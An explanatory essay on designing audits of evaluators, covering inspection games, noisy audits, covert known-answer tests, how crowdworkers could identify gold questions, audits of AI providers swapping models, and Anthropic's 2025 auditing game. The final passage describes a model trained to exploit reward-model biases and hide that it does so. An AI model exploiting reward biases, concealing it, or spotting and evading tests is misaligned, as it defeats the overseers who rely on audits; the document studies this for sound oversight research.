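Suppose the site can't fine anyone but can commit itself to revealing every check. The best contract for a single image pays a worker only if a second worker sees the image and agrees. If the site checks an image with probability q, it pays $0.40/q for a confirmed rejection and about $0.021/q for a confirmed approval. At a 1% check rate, these payments are $40 and $2.11. The payment for rejection is much higher because only 5% of images deserve rejection, so a worker who rejected everything would seldom get paid. A careful worker earns an average of 4 cents an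 image, 2 cents from rejections and 2 cents from approvals, and half of the total is rent. A worker who guesses earns 2 cents for no effort, which is no better than the careful worker's 2 cents of rent. These averages don't depend on the check rate, so the site can check as rarely as it likes, and its total cost per image approaches 4 cents as checks become rarer.

This contract fails if the site can hide the second worker's answer. The site would agree to pay $40 for a confirmed rejection and then claim that it had never checked the image. Bohren and Kravitz call this *partial commitment*, in which the site can hide an answer but can't invent one. The site must then pay workers unless it produces a mismatch, which makes checks useful for keeping wages down. With two people looking at every image, Bohren and Kravitz put the cost at about 10 cents an image, although their general formula gives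 8 cents.

Putting ten images in a job lowers the cost in every case. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten answers, and the site can set the payments so that no sequence is a better guess than any other. A worker who guesses then earns only 1/1,024 of what a careful worker earns, so the rent almost disappears. The table gives the expected payment per image under their formulas, including payments to the second workers.

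| Contract | One image per job | Ten images per job |
|---|---|---|
| Site reveals every check, and pay depends on the answers | Just over 4 cents | Just over 2 cents |
| Site can hide checks, and pay depends on the answers | 8 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Site can hide checks and pays a flat fee for accepted work | 80 cents | 9.9 cents |

Employers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, usually pay a flat fee. A flat fee is expensive here because even constant checking rarely catches a worker who approves everything.

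These differences determine whether the work is worth buying. The site gains $1 from each correct decision. If it approved every image unseen, it would be right 95% of the time, so having people look is worth at most 5 cents an image, and the site should hire them at 4 cents but not at 8. Grouping ten images makes hiring worthwhile even if the site can hide checks, as long as pay depends on the answers. A flat fee is too expensive in both columns.

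The 2-cent result has practical problems. In the version that Bohren and Kravitz describe, the site decides separately whether to check each image and pays only if it has checked all ten. At a check rate of 10%, this happens once in ten billion jobs, and the payment for correctly approving ten images would be about $3.3 million. The site could avoid such rare and large payments by sending whole jobs to a second worker. But about 95% of a careful worker's expected pay would still come from jobs with three or more unacceptable images, which make up little more than 1% of all jobs, so most workers would wait a very long time to earn the average. The 3.8-cent contract also concentrates pay on rare answers, and it needs a second worker for more than 80% of the images.

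### Making the commitment credible

An evaluator usually can't tell whether the principal is auditing at the promised rate. Someone who does 20 jobs under an audit rate of 21% should expect about four audits, but will see two or fewer roughly 18% of the time. Two is also the number they should expect if the principal has secretly cut the rate to 10%. The principal therefore needs a way to show that it has not interfered with the selection.

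The principal can use a published lottery to choose which jobs to audit. Before the work starts, the principal numbers the jobs and publishes a rule that turns a future public number, such as the result of a national lottery, into a list of jobs to audit. Evaluators hand in their work before the draw. Afterwards, anyone can apply the rule and see which jobs the principal has to check. Nobody can know the list in advance, and the principal can't drop a job from it unnoticed. Von Stengel's proposal for treaties also relies on a public randomising device.

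A public draw would also help the image-screening site. Workers would know which images had gone to a second person, so the site could no longer avoid a payment by pretending it hadn't checked. In the one-image case, this could lower the cost from 8 cents towards 4. When the list of jobs is confidential, an outside party such as an accounting firm could make the draw and certify the result.

Neither kind of draw ensures that the audits are thorough. A principal that expects to find nothing could glance at each selected job and pass it. It can reduce this temptation by hiring an outside firm to do the audits and paying in advance, with no refund for cancelled audits. This removes the saving that tempts the principal to stop auditing in the basic game. Delegation works only if the principal cannot quietly renegotiate the contract once evaluators have become careful.

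The outside auditor may be careless too, especially when almost all the work is good and a report of "no fault found" is nearly always right. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes secretly telling workers to shirk occasionally and paying the monitor for noticing. A principal could do the same by including some deliberately careless work in the jobs it sends for audit. It would then have evidence of whether the auditor was checking, even in a month when no evaluator had been careless.

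Commitment can thus make audits rare and effective, as long as the audits identify careless work correctly. If they sometimes flag careful work as careless, grouping jobs becomes risky for evaluators, because one mistaken verdict can cost them the pay for all ten. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always reveals whether an applicant lied, and they leave noisy or partial verification to future work. So a buyer of preference labels can't yet use their method to set an audit rate, because the buyer's auditor may disagree with a labeller who read every word.

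## When an audit cannot reliably tell good work from bad

Auditors of preference labels and safety tests sometimes pass careless work or fail careful work. This weakens any audit scheme, because a principal can reward only the care that its auditors recognise.

Two probabilities describe the quality of an audit. The *detection rate*, d, is the chance that it condemns careless work. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the chance that it condemns careful work. A careful evaluator now bears the cost of effort and may also lose the stake by mistake. At an audit rate of q, careful work costs e + qfS on average and careless work costs qdS, so taking care is worthwhile if

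e + qfS ≤ qdS, which means q ≥ e/((d − f)S).

In the running example, effort costs $20 and the stake is $100.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 33% |
| 100% | 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 133%, which is impossible |

In the last row, evaluators would be careless even if the principal audited everything, because an audit costs a careless evaluator $40 on average and a careful one $25, and the $15 difference doesn't cover the $20 of effort. No audit rate makes evaluators careful unless d − f is at least e/S, which is 0.2 here. An audit that checks labels against a second labeller's can easily fall short of this. If careful people agree on only 60% of pairs, as Banerjee and colleagues' two labellers did on summaries, an audit that condemns every mismatch catches 50% of random clicks but also condemns 40%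 of careful labels, so d − f is only 0.1.

Missing 40% of careless work weakens the incentive to take care as much as condemning 40% of careful work, because the incentive depends only on the difference between the rates at which careless and careful work are condemned. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, credit this result to Png (1986). Missed faults make careless evaluators less likely to be penalised, and false alarms make care less useful as protection against a penalty.

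False convictions and false acquittals weaken deterrence equally only if people are indifferent to risk. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, show that false convictions weaken it more for people who dislike risk. An innocent person who is fined has gained nothing from a crime, and so ends up poorer than a guilty person who pays the same fine. In two laboratory experiments, Rizzolli and Stanca let participants steal from one another under different error rates. Both errors weakened deterrence, false convictions more so. The difference disappeared when they held the expected utility gain from stealing constant, so ordinary dislike of risk seems to explain it, rather than any special resentment of injustice.

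### Paying careful evaluators for the risk

A larger stake lowers the threshold. At a stake of $1,000, even the audit in the last row deters carelessness if the principal checks about 13% of jobs. But an evaluator who is always careful would then wrongly lose $1,000 on about one job in thirty, or $33 a job on average. Evaluators who expect this will turn the work down unless the fee covers the expected loss.

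At the lowest audit rate that works, the average loss from false alarms is

qfS = ef/(d − f).

Raising the stake allows fewer audits but does not reduce the extra pay, because the stake cancels out of the calculation. The extra pay stays at $33 for this audit and $10 for one with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Evaluators who dislike risk will want extra pay that exceeds their average loss, and will want more still as the stake grows. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistakes generally lower the best penalty for such people, and that mistaken convictions discourage them from useful activities.

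If the evaluator has only the fee to lose, the fee must be at least e/(q(d − f)). With the weak audit, that is $133 a job even if the principal audits every job. A careful evaluator would keep the fee three times in four, and so earn $100 on average for $20 of effort.

False alarms also make the principal throw away good work, at a cost, K, of $50 each in this example. If the principal commits to auditing 50% of jobs, and audits flag 60% of bad work and 20% of good work, it spends $5 a job on audits, loses $5 in good work and pays $10 to cover the evaluator's risk. The total is $20 a job on top of the cost of effort, compared with $2 for perfect audits.

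### The careless rate with imperfect audits

Without commitment, errors also increase the amount of careless work that remains. Let x again be the careless rate. An audit saves the principal B with probability xd, costs c for certain, and destroys good work with probability (1 − x)f. The principal is indifferent to auditing when

xdB = c + (1 − x)fK, so x = (c + fK)/(dB + fK).

With c = $10, B = $200 and K = $50, the careless rate rises from 5% to 20/130, or about 15%. The table gives the results for 1,000 pieces of work.

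| | Perfect audits | 60% detection, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 200 | 500 |
| Careless pieces | 50 | 154 |
| Careless pieces accepted | 40 | 108 |
| Careless pieces rejected | 10 | 46 |
| Careful pieces rejected | 0 | 85 |
| Principal's loss | $10,000 | about $30,800 |

Almost two-thirds of the rejected pieces are careful work. An evaluator who disputes a failed audit is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, and the principal has good reason to hesitate before imposing a large penalty.

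Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reaches a similar result for arms control, without including the cost of inspection. Free audits would eliminate careless work if they were always right. If they sometimes raise false alarms, a careless rate of fK/(dB + fK), or 7.7% in this example, remains because the principal wants to avoid rejecting good work.

Avenhaus then lets the inspector commit to how strict the inspection will be. The inspector always inspects, and a stricter test catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The inspector does best by announcing the lowest false-alarm rate that gives the other side no reason to cheat, and the other side then complies. A principal could do the same by publishing the pass mark for an audit before the work starts. If it set the mark after the work was in and expected most of the work to be careful, it would be tempted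 to be lenient, and evaluators who foresaw this would stop taking care.

### When more checking helps

Extra reviewers improve an audit if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three reviewers judge each audited job and the principal condemns it only if at least two find it careless. The detection rate rises from 60% to 65%, the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the required audit rate falls from 50% to 37%. Each audit now costs $30, so the principal spends $11 a job on audits instead of $5. But it loses less good work and pays evaluators less for bearing risk, so its total cost falls from $20 to about $17.

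Judging many jobs together helps more. Suppose a buyer uses the weak audit that condemns 40% of careless labels and 25% of careful ones to check 100 labels from each labeller. A rule that condemns anyone with 33 or more failures will catch about 94% of careless labellers and wrongly condemn fewer than 5% of careful ones. The fee for the whole batch can then serve as the stake, and it needs to be only about 12% more than the value of the effort.

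This calculation assumes that labellers are either careful throughout or careless throughout. A labeller who skimped on a third of the labels would fail the audit about 29% of the time, and at that fee the effort saved is worth the risk. Liu and colleagues find that when labellers respond strategically in this way, a larger sample helps much less than standard statistics would suggest.

Auditing a larger sample does not correct a bias that auditors share with careless evaluators. Suppose the longer of two chatbot answers is better in 60 pairs out of 100, but the buyer's auditors prefer long answers and choose the longer one in 90. A careful labeller who gets every pair right disagrees with them on 30 pairs, while one who always clicks the longer answer without reading disagrees on only 10. Careful work would then fail the audit more often than careless work, so a bigger stake would strengthen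 the incentive to be careless. Hiring more auditors with the same preference would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong result.

Factory inspections provide some evidence that what an audit finds depends on the auditor. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported fewer violations if they had less experience or training, or had visited the same supplier before. A repeat visit may find fewer violations because the supplier has fixed some. But a team's lack of training doesn't improve a factory, so unless less-trained teams went to better factories, they probably missed violations. A principal therefore can't assume that d is the same for all its auditors.

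### Widespread and concentrated faults

An audit that rarely notices a fault can still expose a widespread one. If a share α of the work is faulty, the chance that n random checks catch at least one fault is

1 − (1 − αd)^n.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to companies that sell access to AI language models. A provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one its customers pay for, or by doing the model's arithmetic at lower precision. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and, once the answer arrives, asks for a cryptographic proof of how far the provider's computation departed from the promised model's.

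If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check catches only 1% of those, each check has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider. About 3,000 checks then give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This number does not depend on how many requests the provider handles, even if that is billions a day. In tests on four open models, Guo and colleagues' method caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers computed at lower precision, and at least 42% of answers from a smaller substitute model.

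The 95% figure assumes no false alarms. Guo and colleagues saw none in their tests and estimate the rate at less than one in 100,000. To allow for false alarms, their rule tolerates up to three alarms a day in 3,000 checks. An honest provider would break this rule less than once in ten million days. A provider that cheated on 10% of requests would break it on roughly one day in three, so it would still be very unlikely to go undetected for a month. But if checks raised false alarms on 0.1% of honest answers, an honest provider would trigger about three alarms a day and a cheating one about six, and the auditor could not reliably distinguish the two using one day's results.

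The provider must also be unable to recognise an auditor's request. Avenhaus gives an example from public transport. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors recovered only about half their cost in fines, whereas Avenhaus's model predicts that they should break even. Avenhaus suggests this is partly because habitual fare dodgers spot the inspectors before the inspectors can check any tickets.

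Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because one that rarely cheats saves little money. But a safety tester might carry out 999 of 1,000 test runs properly and skip the one that would have revealed dangerous behaviour. If an auditor rechecks 100 runs at random and notices 60% of the faults in the runs it rechecks, it has a 6% chance of catching the skipped run. Rechecking all 1,000 raises that chance only to 60%.

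A principal can improve these odds by auditing the most important runs more often. Avenhaus mentions an arms-control analysis in which inspectors do best to concentrate on the areas where cheating is most profitable, although cheating concentrates there too. To do this, the principal must know in advance which runs matter most, and it may not know that for a new kind of danger.

### Effort moves to what the auditor can measure

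So far the evaluator has chosen only how much effort to make. Evaluators also choose where to direct it, and audits can pull it towards the wrong tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking, which the tests did not measure.

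A safety tester similarly might divide its time between documenting standard test runs, which an auditor can check, and looking for unexpected behaviour, which an auditor can't easily assess. Let m be the value of an extra hour of documentation, u the value of an hour of looking for surprises, and h the number of hours of looking that each extra hour of documentation displaces. Leaving aside the tester's dislike of risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per hour of documentation comes to

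m − hu.

If documentation is worth $30 an hour, looking for surprises is worth $80 an hour, and each hour of documentation displaces a quarter of an hour of looking, the best reward for documentation is $10 an hour. If it displaces half an hour, the formula gives −$10, so the principal shouldn't reward documentation at all, even though it is useful and easy to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a building contractor whose work is worthless if they entirely neglect qualities that nobody can measure. The best contract of the kind they consider pays a fixed sum and ignores measured performance, such as finishing on time. The result depends on their assumption that people will willingly do some work without reward. That is plausible for a professional safety tester who cares about the subject, but an anonymous labeller on a fixed fee may just click at random, so a distorting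 audit of the labeller could still be better than none.

Audits that wrongly fault good work also distort how evaluators behave. Polinsky and Shavell mention that people often take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. An evaluator might write long justifications for obvious answers, or give the answer an auditor is likely to expect rather than the one that seems right.

As one remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose dividing the work according to how easy it is to measure. One firm could run the standard tests under random audits and strong incentives, and another could look for surprises for a fixed fee. This would be hard with preference labels, because the person who chooses between the answers also has to read them, and nobody sees whether they do.

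### Evaluators who hide their faults

Evaluators can also spend effort making bad work look good. In *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (2016), Plambeck and Taylor study factories that can either prevent harm to workers and the environment or hide the dangers from the buyer's auditors. Taylor's examples in a Newswise release include software that produces two sets of reports, hidden waste-water pipes and coached employees. A labeller could similarly use a chatbot to write convincing reasons for random choices.

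Plambeck and Taylor find that under some conditions, more auditing leads a supplier to put more effort into hiding and less into preventing harm. In a made-up example of how this can happen, an evaluator with a $100 stake has four options. An audit finds every fault, but only one in ten if the evaluator has faked the records.

| Evaluator's choice | Cost of effort | Faulty jobs | Expected cost at 25% audit rate | Expected cost at 40% audit rate |
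|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | $0 | 100% | $25.00 | $40 |
| Some care | $8 | 30% | $15.50 | $20 |
| No care, faked records | $14 | 100% | $16.50 | $18 |
| Full care | $20 | 0% | $20.00 | $20 |

At an audit rate of 25%, the evaluator takes some care. At 40%, faking the records is cheaper, so the evaluator fakes them and stops taking care, and every job is faulty. But the share of audits that find a fault drops from 30% to 10%, so a principal that looked only at audit results would think the extra audits had worked. Full care becomes the cheapest option only when the audit rate passes 60%.

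A larger stake can backfire for the same reason. At the 40% audit rate, halving the stake to $50 would make taking some care cheaper than faking ($14 against $16). Plambeck and Taylor likewise find that when auditing backfires, cutting a supplier's profit margin leads it to take more care, because it has less to lose by failing an audit. This is the opposite of the usual advice to make the relationship more valuable so that the supplier has more at stake.

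According to Plambeck and Taylor, a high chance of hiding faults successfully is enough to make auditing backfire. They think such conditions are common or becoming so, but their evidence is anecdotal. The safest response is to make hiding more expensive. In the example, faking records would never be the cheapest option if it cost $17 instead of $14. Penalties are less dependable. The Newswise release, based on an early version of the research, recommends penalising suppliers, but Plambeck and Taylor warn in the published paper that penalties for causing harm or trying to deceive an auditor can also backfire.

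Random timing is usually still worthwhile when the audited organisation can hide problems. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* models a principal auditing an organisation that alone knows when a problem has occurred and can make audits less effective. The principal should audit at random unless hiding works poorly and the organisation can't afford to fix the problem on its own, in which case a fixed schedule is better.

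### A cheap check before a costly one

A principal can recover some of the lost accuracy by starting each audit with a quick check and paying for a thorough review only if the quick check flags the work. Suppose a quick check costs $2 and flags 90% of careless work and 40% of careful work. A thorough review costs $20 per flagged job and rejects 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. If the two checks err independently, the combined detection rate is 81% and the false-alarm rate is 4%.

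An audit of careful work then costs $10 on average, the same as the single audit with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The required audit rate falls from 50% to 26%. The principal's total cost, including rejected good work and extra pay for risk, falls from $20 a job to about $4. Giving every audited job the thorough review would cost about $9.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) works out the best contracts that use a cheap check to decide when to run a costly one, for customers who can't see which AI model a provider is using. One example uses existing data on three OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts. The cheap check was whether an answer ran to more than 250 characters, and the costly one was a comparison with a reference model's answer. Under the best contract, the customer runs the comparison only on short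 answers, and pays 47 cents for a short answer that wins it and 3 cents for any long answer.

This gives the provider a reason to use the most expensive of the three models. The customer gains an average of $1.00 an answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the first result. Saig and colleagues calculated these figures from benchmark data, assuming that a winning answer was worth $2, so the figures don't show how real providers would respond. A provider might, for instance, learn to make its answers longer or shorter.

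The best time to run extra tests also depends on their cost. In a second case, the customer runs two tests on a provider's code and can then run eight more. When tests are cheap, the extra ones are most useful after the code has passed both initial tests. When tests cost more, the customer should run the extra ones only after two failures, and when they cost more still, it should not run them.

If the customer can also choose to inspect at random, no contract is best, because the customer can always do better by inspecting less often and making larger payments, as in the image-screening example. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if pay can't be higher after an inspection than without one, or if the customer can't commit to an inspection rate. Random inspection can still save money under either restriction.

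They also show that a computer can find the best contract efficiently if the two checks are independent, or if the provider has only a few models to choose from. In general, even finding a near-optimal contract is computationally intractable. Independence matters for accuracy too. If the thorough reviewer in the earlier example saw the quick check's result and agreed with it, the false-alarm rate would be 40% instead of 4%. The principal's total cost would then be $28 a job, more than with the single $10 audit.

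## Testing evaluators with known answers

Noisy audits are unreliable partly because the auditor doesn't know the right answer either. A principal can avoid this problem by hiding cases with known answers among the ordinary work. Suppose careful labellers get such a case right 98% of the time and random clickers get it right half the time. An audit that flags every wrong answer then has a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The difference is 0.48, compared with 0.1 for the audit that checked summaries against a second labeller. With ten such cases and one mistake allowed, about 98% of careful labellers and 1% of random clickers pass.

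### The restaurant till

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), the working paper behind Rahman's 2012 article, introduces the idea with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to count the till herself, so she hires Bob to count it every night and report whether the money matches the bills.

A flat wage gives Bob no reason to lie or to count. If Ann pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob can report one every night without opening the till. If she pays a bonus for each night without a mismatch, he can report that instead. Both bonuses reward a particular answer, and Ann can't tell whether the answer is accurate.

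In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't be sure which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

The wage must be high enough to make counting better for Bob than guessing. Suppose counting costs Bob $20 of effort and Ann takes money one night in ten. If Bob never counts and always reports that the till is correct, he still gets paid nine nights in ten. Counting is worthwhile only if the wage minus $20 is at least 90% of the wage, so Ann has to pay at least $200 a night. If she took money every other night, $40 would be enough.

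The simple rule goes wrong if a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, because Bob loses his wage even though his report was correct. He will still report mismatches if Ann causes most of them, but if theft is more common than her tests, he does better by keeping quiet. Ann can fix this by recounting the till whenever Bob reports a mismatch that she didn't cause.

### Robinson and Friday

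Rahman's formal example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday $1 of effort and monitoring costs Robinson $1. Robinson sees whether Friday worked if he monitors, but learns nothing if he rests.

With probability μ the owner tells Friday to work, and otherwise she secretly tells him to shirk. Separately, with probability σ, she asks Robinson to monitor. Neither man is paid on days when she doesn't ask Robinson to monitor. On days when she does, the payments are as follows:

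| Owner's secret instruction to Friday | Robinson reports that Friday worked | Robinson reports that Friday shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Robinson gets 1/μ, Friday gets 1/σ | Neither gets anything |
| Shirk | Neither gets anything | Robinson gets 1/(1 − μ), Friday gets nothing |

Suppose the owner tells Friday to work 90% of the time and asks Robinson to monitor 20% of the time. Robinson gets $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting shirking. When she asks him to monitor, he has three options:

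- If he monitors, he earns 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10, or $2 on average. After $1 of effort, he is $1 better off.
- If he rests and reports that Friday worked, he earns 0.9 × $1.11, or $1.
- If he rests and reports that Friday shirked, he earns 0.1 × $10, or $1.

Robinson gains nothing by resting, and slightly larger payments would make monitoring strictly better. Friday has no reason to disobey either, because working costs him $1 and earns him $5 one day in five, an average of $1 a day.

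Ann could give Bob the same reason to count by replacing his single wage with uneven payments of $200 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $22.22 for correctly reporting none. She would then pay an average of $40 a night instead of $200, and half of the $40 would be rent, meaning pay beyond what compensates him for counting.

The payments grow as the tests and the monitoring become rarer. If the owner tells Friday to shirk only one day in 1,000, she must pay Robinson $1,000 for noticing. If she asks Robinson to monitor only one day in 1,000, she must pay Friday $1,000 when Robinson does. Rahman accepts that real principals may be unable to pay such sums, but notes that the prospect of future business can replace some of the money. The owner also loses Friday's work each day he shirks. She can avoid this by asking him to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks,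 and paying Robinson for noticing.

Collusion is a more serious problem. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner told him to do, Robinson can give the right report without checking, and Friday can shirk without anyone finding out. Rahman replies that nothing forces the two to talk, so there is still an equilibrium in which they keep the instructions to themselves. This reply is not very reassuring, because both would be better off talking.

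The contract also relies on the owner being honest about her instructions. Otherwise, she could avoid paying Robinson his $10 by denying that she told Friday to shirk. A principal that plants test cases may be similarly tempted to lie about the answers. It can remove doubt about its honesty by giving the answers to an outsider before the work starts.

### Covert tests and golden questions

Rahman points out that many organisations already use arrangements like Ann's. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by adding images of bombs to their X-ray screens and sending people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Real bombs are so rare that a screener who never looked at the screen would otherwise have an almost perfect record. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, have smuggled nuclear materials across the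 border to test the guards. Police departments have left wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, employers who pay people to judge the quality of images include some images whose quality the employers already know.

In data labelling, test cases with known answers are called gold or golden questions. Their correct answers need to include every option, because if the first option were always right, a labeller who always clicked it would pass. They cost money even after someone has worked out the answers, because the buyer pays for labels it doesn't need.

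Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays labellers a fixed amount, plus a bonus if their estimated commitment reaches a pass mark. The company estimates commitment from their answers to golden questions, on a scale from zero for random clicking to one for full attention. For example, a labeller who gets 90 of 100 questions right has an estimated commitment of 0.8, because reading 80 properly and guessing the other 20 would also give about 90 right answers.

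Even a labeller who works exactly as hard as the company wants may fail through bad luck, and the company has to pay extra for that risk. Liu and colleagues prove that with n golden questions and a well-chosen pass mark, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to

1/√(n log n).

Nearly everyone who works at this level passes, so the variance is close to the chance of failing. The same rate limits the company's loss from being unable to choose the labeller's effort itself. No contract of this kind can guarantee a faster rate in every case.

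An ordinary statistical test improves much faster with more questions. If a labeller's commitment stayed a fixed distance above the pass mark, the chance of an unlucky failure would fall exponentially as the company added questions. But a labeller who is almost certain to pass can ease off with little risk of failing. Extra effort is worthwhile only close to the pass mark, where it noticeably changes the chance of getting the bonus. The company therefore has to move the mark closer to the effort it wants as it adds questions, which cancels much of the benefit of the larger test.

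The table applies a formula from Liu and colleagues' proof to a simple case. Each golden answer's score varies around the labeller's effort with a standard deviation of one, and the bonus is about 2.5 times the cost of one more unit of effort.

| Golden questions | Chance of failing if the pass mark has to move | Chance of failing if effort and pass mark stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
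| 100 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

Paying for each correct golden answer, with no pass mark, does better on this measure because the company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how hard labellers work.

### Choosing the questions

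Their theory implies two criteria for a golden question. It should have a highly certain answer, since otherwise a wrong answer may just reflect a different opinion. It should also have the same format as the ordinary questions, so that labellers can't recognise it and make an effort only on the test.

Liu and colleagues find test questions with a reward model, an AI model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They select the pairs of answers it is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences for over 90% of pairs in the tenth it was most confident about. They suggest that human experts then check the selected pairs, and recommend using from a few tens of questions up to a hundred.

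The two criteria conflict. Questions with very certain answers tend to be easy, and a labeller who skims may get them right while doing badly on closer pairs. Golden questions are therefore better at catching random clicking than skimming. Using a reward model also risks building its biases, such as favouring long answers, into the answer key unless the experts notice them.

Liu and colleagues tried their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer one in each. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the basic payment. For 45 people, the test questions were golden questions that looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

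| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven, for those who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, for those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions were slightly better at separating good labellers from worse ones, as the theory predicts. But with 45 people in each group and seven questions each, chance could easily produce a four-point difference. Everyone was also eligible for a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The experiment also didn't test difficult judgements, because the other seven questions had fairly clear answers too.

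### Workers who spot the test

The main objection to known-answer tests is that evaluators may learn to recognise them. In the running example, careful work costs $20, the stake is $100 and planted cases always expose carelessness. If evaluators recognise a share r of the planted cases and take care only on those, the share of planted cases needed to make them careful throughout is

20/(100 − 80r).

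To keep one unrecognised test for every four real tasks, tests with known answers would have to make up 20% of the work if evaluators recognise none of them, 33% if they recognise half, and 56% if they recognise four in five. In the last case, more than half the work would produce nothing new.

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows how workers could recognise gold questions that look exactly like the others. Good gold questions are expensive, so buyers make a small number and show them to many workers. In a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones, run with the default settings of the labelling platform Figure Eight, three workers answer each ordinary question. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions and then gets pages of nine ordinary questions and one gold one. If each worker does nine pages, each gold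 question appears about 14 times by the end of the job. If each does only one page, it appears about 73 times.

Workers who compare the questions they receive can find the gold ones by counting, because gold questions are repeated more often than ordinary ones. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that turns each question into a short code and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often each code appears and flags the questions that are probably gold. Similar questions produce similar codes, so small changes to a gold question don't hide it. The codes don't reveal the questions, which protects the workers if the buyer obtains the data.

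Checco and colleagues tested the idea on records of a real job in which 336 workers had classified sentences about politics. They simulated what would happen if all the workers shared information, worked only on the questions the plug-in flagged and guessed the rest. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark. When there were fewer gold questions or fewer answers to each ordinary question, workers could finish in about a fifth of the time once the plug-in had enough data. In a second job, they could save about half their time. But if only 10% of workers took part, they would save almost no time.

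Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues recruited 244 people to decide whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group worked as usual, while a second used a plug-in that correctly showed which questions were gold questions. After a few pages, workers in the second group spent longer on the gold questions, but their accuracy on the others did not fall. The second group's overall accuracy was 87.3%, against 79.4% in the first. A third group used a plug-in that missed a third of the gold questions and gave an uncertain result for another third. This group did no better or worse than the first.

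Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests were may have made the work less stressful. But the workers had received the plug-in from the buyer itself and knew they were in an experiment. Workers who had secretly installed the plug-in to save time might well neglect the unmarked questions.

### Making planted cases harder to recognise

Most of the remedies Checco and colleagues consider are expensive or easy to get round. They estimate that increasing the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to labelling costs. Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference in their simulations. Buyers could look for people who answer too quickly, but this would also penalise fast, honest workers, and dishonest ones could slow down by doing several tasks at once. Buyers could also check whether workers agree on ordinary questions, which is the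 starting point of peer prediction, but colluding workers could defeat a simple version of this by all choosing the first option whenever they weren't being tested.

Keeping the same workers for longer helps more, because fewer people then take the opening quiz and each gold question appears less often. Generating a new gold question for every worker would be better still, but this takes careful design, because each question would have to differ enough from the others to produce a different code.

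Liu and colleagues' selection method could also make golden questions harder to spot, although they did not propose it for this purpose. The method picks golden questions from the pairs that the buyer wants labelled anyway, so they need not appear more often than the rest, and labellers could not identify them by counting. Labellers might still guess that the most obvious pairs are the tests. The buyer could instead choose the questions after the labels are in, which would make this an ordinary random audit restricted to pairs with clear answers. The audit would still show little about how carefully labellers had treated the difficult pairs.

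### Models with a planted flaw

A safety tester may spend weeks on a single model, so a principal can't hide a hundred small test cases in the work. It can instead give the tester a model with a planted flaw. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, ran such an exercise in 2025, which it called an auditing game. In the terms used here, the game was an audit of the investigators' work as evaluators.

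*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the flaw worked. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, according to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to answers that recommended films or encouraged people to vote. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

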